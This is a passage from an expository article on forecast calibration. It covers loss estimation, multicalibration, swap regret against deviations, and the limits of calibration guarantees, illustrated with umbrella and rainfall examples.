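The first step of the proof is useful by itself, because it lets a user closely estimate the total loss by adding up the expected losses under the forecasts. For squared loss, a forecast of $p$ implies an expected loss of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 for a forecast of 0.6. Over the ten days, the expected losses add up to 2.4, which is the actual total. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) studies when someone can improve on this estimate.

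However, the estimate is wrong for each place. It gives 1.2 for both the coast and the hills, while the actual losses are 1.0 and 1.4. Anyone who noticed this could predict the losses better than the forecasts do, and would have found two groups in which the forecasts are miscalibrated. Gollakota and colleagues prove that this connection holds generally for a fixed population and binary outcomes. A better loss estimate reveals a failure of multicalibration, and a failure that affects the loss leads to a better estimate. In their experiments with several types of model, a separately trained loss predictor improved more on the model's own estimate when the multicalibration error was larger.

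A correct loss estimate doesn't imply good forecasts. A forecaster who always predicts 1/2 has a squared loss of 1/4 every day, so the estimate is correct whatever the outcome. For squared loss, $h_\ell(p) = 1 - 2p$, which is zero at $p = 1/2$, so errors at that forecast have no effect on the test.

### Regret for changing one's decisions

So far the comparison has been with rules that ignore the forecasts. A user might also ask, "On the days when I left my umbrella at home, should I have carried it?" This alternative depends on what the user did. It is called a deviation, which is a function $\phi$ that maps each action $z$ to an action $\phi(z)$.

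Farina and Perdomo handle deviations by forecasting the losses themselves. The outcome $y_t$ is now a vector that determines the loss of every action, and an action $z$ is a vector whose loss is the inner product $y_t \cdot z$. For the umbrella, $y_t$ lists the cost of carrying it and the cost of leaving it, and the action vector is $(1,0)$ for carrying and $(0,1)$ for leaving. The user takes the best response to the forecast, $\sigma(p) = \arg\min_z p \cdot z$. The regret for not having used $\phi$ is

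$$\mathrm{Regret}_T(\phi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{p \sim D_t}\bigl[y_t\cdot\bigl(\sigma(p) - \phi(\sigma(p))\bigr)\bigr] .$$

Let the test be $h_\phi(p) = \sigma(p) - \phi(\sigma(p))$, the difference between the two actions. Writing $y_t$ as $(y_t - p) + p$ splits the regret into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T(\phi) = \mathrm{MCErr}_T(h_\phi) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{p \sim D_t}\bigl[p\cdot\sigma(p) - p\cdot\phi(\sigma(p))\bigr] \;\le\; \mathrm{MCErr}_T(h_\phi) .$$

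The second part is never positive, because no action has a lower forecast loss than $\sigma(p)$.

Only an upper bound on the error is necessary, so the class doesn't have to contain $-h_\phi$. Suppose the forecast chance of rain is 0.4 on 20 days, and the commuter leaves the umbrella at home each time. The deviation is to carry it instead. Here are two possible records:

| Wet days | Cost paid | Cost of carrying | Regret | Error on $h_\phi$ |
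|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24 | 20 | 4 | $2 \times (12 - 8) = 8$ |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | −16 | $2 \times (2 - 8) = -12$ |

In the first record, the forecasts were too low and the commuter should have carried the umbrella. In the second, the forecasts were far too high, but lower ones would have led to the same decision. An absolute-value definition would penalise this harmless error too.

If $\phi$ is constant, this is ordinary regret against a fixed action. Low regret against every possible $\phi$ is called low swap regret. If every player in a repeated game has sublinear swap regret, the recorded frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria. A correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution of all players' actions in which no player, told only their own action, could expect to gain by switching to another. Players who respond to calibrated forecasts have low swap regret, which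 explains Foster and Vohra's result about games.

Farina and Perdomo refine this link by matching tests to deviations, so a user who cares about only a few deviations needs only the corresponding tests. The older result is the case where $\phi$ can be any function. Their version also lets the deviation depend on the context, for example "carry it, but only on the coast".

Even for swap regret, it is enough to group the forecasts by the action they lead to, which is much coarser than grouping them by value. With ten actions, there are $10^{10}$ deviations, but each combines at most ten of the 90 possible replacements of one action by another. The error on a deviation is the sum of the errors on its replacements, so the regret can stay at order $\sqrt{T}$. Binned calibration of a forecast with ten coordinates would give a bound of order $T^{11/12}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants,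 that is about 316,000, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{T}$.

The approach also helps when the actions form a continuous set in $d$ dimensions and the deviations are linear. Earlier methods had to work out which linear functions keep every action inside the set, which is computationally hard. A forecaster can instead pass the tests for all linear functions up to some size, because passing extra tests does no harm. With standard scaling, this improves the regret bound from order $d^4\sqrt{T}$ to $d^{5/2}\sqrt{T}$.

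### Correcting the past without foreseeing the future

A user can't conclude from these results that the forecast for a particular day is good. The results bound totals over many rounds, and a single round can change the total on a bounded test by at most a fixed amount. Even a long run of bad forecasts may be possible. With four tests, the Hedge bound over 10,000 rounds is about 235, which leaves room for a forecast of 0 on 235 consecutive wet days if the other forecasts are good enough.

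Perdomo and Recht make this point with a forecaster who repeats the previous day's outcome. The total residual never exceeds 1, so over 1,000 days the average forecast is within 0.001 of the frequency of rain. This is close to optimal by this measure, because the last outcome arrives after the last forecast and no algorithm can guarantee a difference below 0.0005.

But if wet and dry days alternate, the commuter who trusts these forecasts gets wet on every wet day and carries an umbrella on every dry one. The total loss over 1,000 days is again 1,500, compared with 1,000 for either always or never carrying an umbrella. Perdomo and Recht say that such predictions come "not by prognostication but by correcting past mistakes". The algorithm just cancels the last residual and doesn't assume that tomorrow will be like today, although its forecasts make it seem to.

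Their example about quantiles is starker. Suppose a forecaster must announce an upper limit for each day's rainfall that holds on 90 percent of days. The forecaster can achieve this without looking at any data, by announcing an absurdly high limit on nine days out of ten and an impossibly low one on the tenth. Statisticians call this property marginal coverage, and a user can conclude little about the weather from it.

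In both examples, the tests were too weak. In the rainfall example, a test restricted to the days with the high limit would show coverage of 100 percent instead of 90. Repeating the last outcome gives an error of 1,000 over the 1,000 days on the commuter's decision test, so a forecaster who had to pass that test could not use this strategy.

A richer context forces the forecasts to be informative as well. Suppose the class contains a test for days after a wet day, a test for days after a dry day, and their negations. When the weather alternates, it rains on every day that follows a dry one. The total residual on those days is the sum of $1 - p_t$, in which nothing can cancel. Over 10,000 days there are about 5,000 such days, and the Hedge bound limits the total to about 235. The average forecast on them must therefore be at least

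$$1 - \frac{235}{5{,}000} \approx 0.95 .$$

For the same reason, the average forecast after a wet day must be at most about 0.05. The forecaster has to use the pattern because the tests can detect it. Multicalibration therefore makes forecasts sharp, meaning close to 0 or 1, wherever some group in the class has nearly certain outcomes. If the outcomes are fair coin tosses, 1/2 is the best possible forecast, however rich the class is.

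A user still can't infer from the guarantee that future forecasts will be accurate. If the weather stops alternating, the forecasts will be wrong until enough errors accumulate to change them. A user who expects the pattern to continue is relying on an assumption about the weather. That kind of assumption holds when the cases are independent draws from one population, and converting the online forecaster to a batch predictor then gives a guarantee for new cases.

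### What lies outside the class

Forecasts can pass a rich class of tests and still be easy to tell apart from reality with a test outside that class. In the rainfall example, Farina and Perdomo's algorithm outputs a distribution that puts all its probability on 51 possible combinations of rainfall in the 50 states. This distribution can match the averages and products that the tests check, but the actual rainfall will almost never equal one of the 51 combinations, so an observer who checked for an exact match would notice the difference at once. Farina and Perdomo also apply the algorithm to data from a physical system with a hidden state. The forecasts become indistinguishable from the data under tests that are linear in the recent observations and their products, but the algorithm never recovers the system's equations.

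A more practical concern is that the user may have information the forecaster lacks. Gollakota and colleagues describe a hospital that screens X-rays with a model trained elsewhere. The model may be multicalibrated for complicated functions of the image, but the hospital also has the patient's medical history and the doctor's observations. Even a simple test that uses this extra information could reveal large errors. The hospital could use these errors to improve the forecasts or to decide when to ask a specialist.

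Two forecasters can also pass the same tests and be useful to different people. Jessica Hullman, in a 2024 post on the Statistical Modeling blog, imagines two equally well calibrated predictors of a state with two parts, say rain and wind. One predicts the rain perfectly but gives no information about the wind, and the other does the reverse. A sailor and a commuter would want different predictors, but neither could choose by comparing calibration. Omniprediction addresses this problem if the family of losses includes both users' losses and the set of rules includes some that predict rain and some that predict wind.

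Hullman doubts that this is as easy in practice as some theorists suggest, because checking many groups takes a lot of data. For a finite class, adding tests weakens the guarantee only slowly. In the example of alternating weather, going from four tests to four million raises the Hedge bound from about 235 to 780, so the average forecast after a dry day must be at least 0.84 instead of 0.95. Small groups are a bigger problem. If a pattern appears on only 500 of the 10,000 days, a bound of 780 on their total residual guarantees nothing, because the total can't exceed 500 anyway. Bounds that adapt to each group's size help, but a pattern that has appeared only a few times can still go uncorrected.

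Limited computing power also restricts how well a forecaster can imitate Nature. By Sandroni's theorem, an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that the true probabilities reliably pass, but the proof gives no efficient method. Garg and colleagues cite a result of Fortnow and Vohra that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, every polynomial-time forecaster fails some tests that the true probabilities pass. To pass such a test by correcting past errors, a forecaster would need an impractical amount of computing power.
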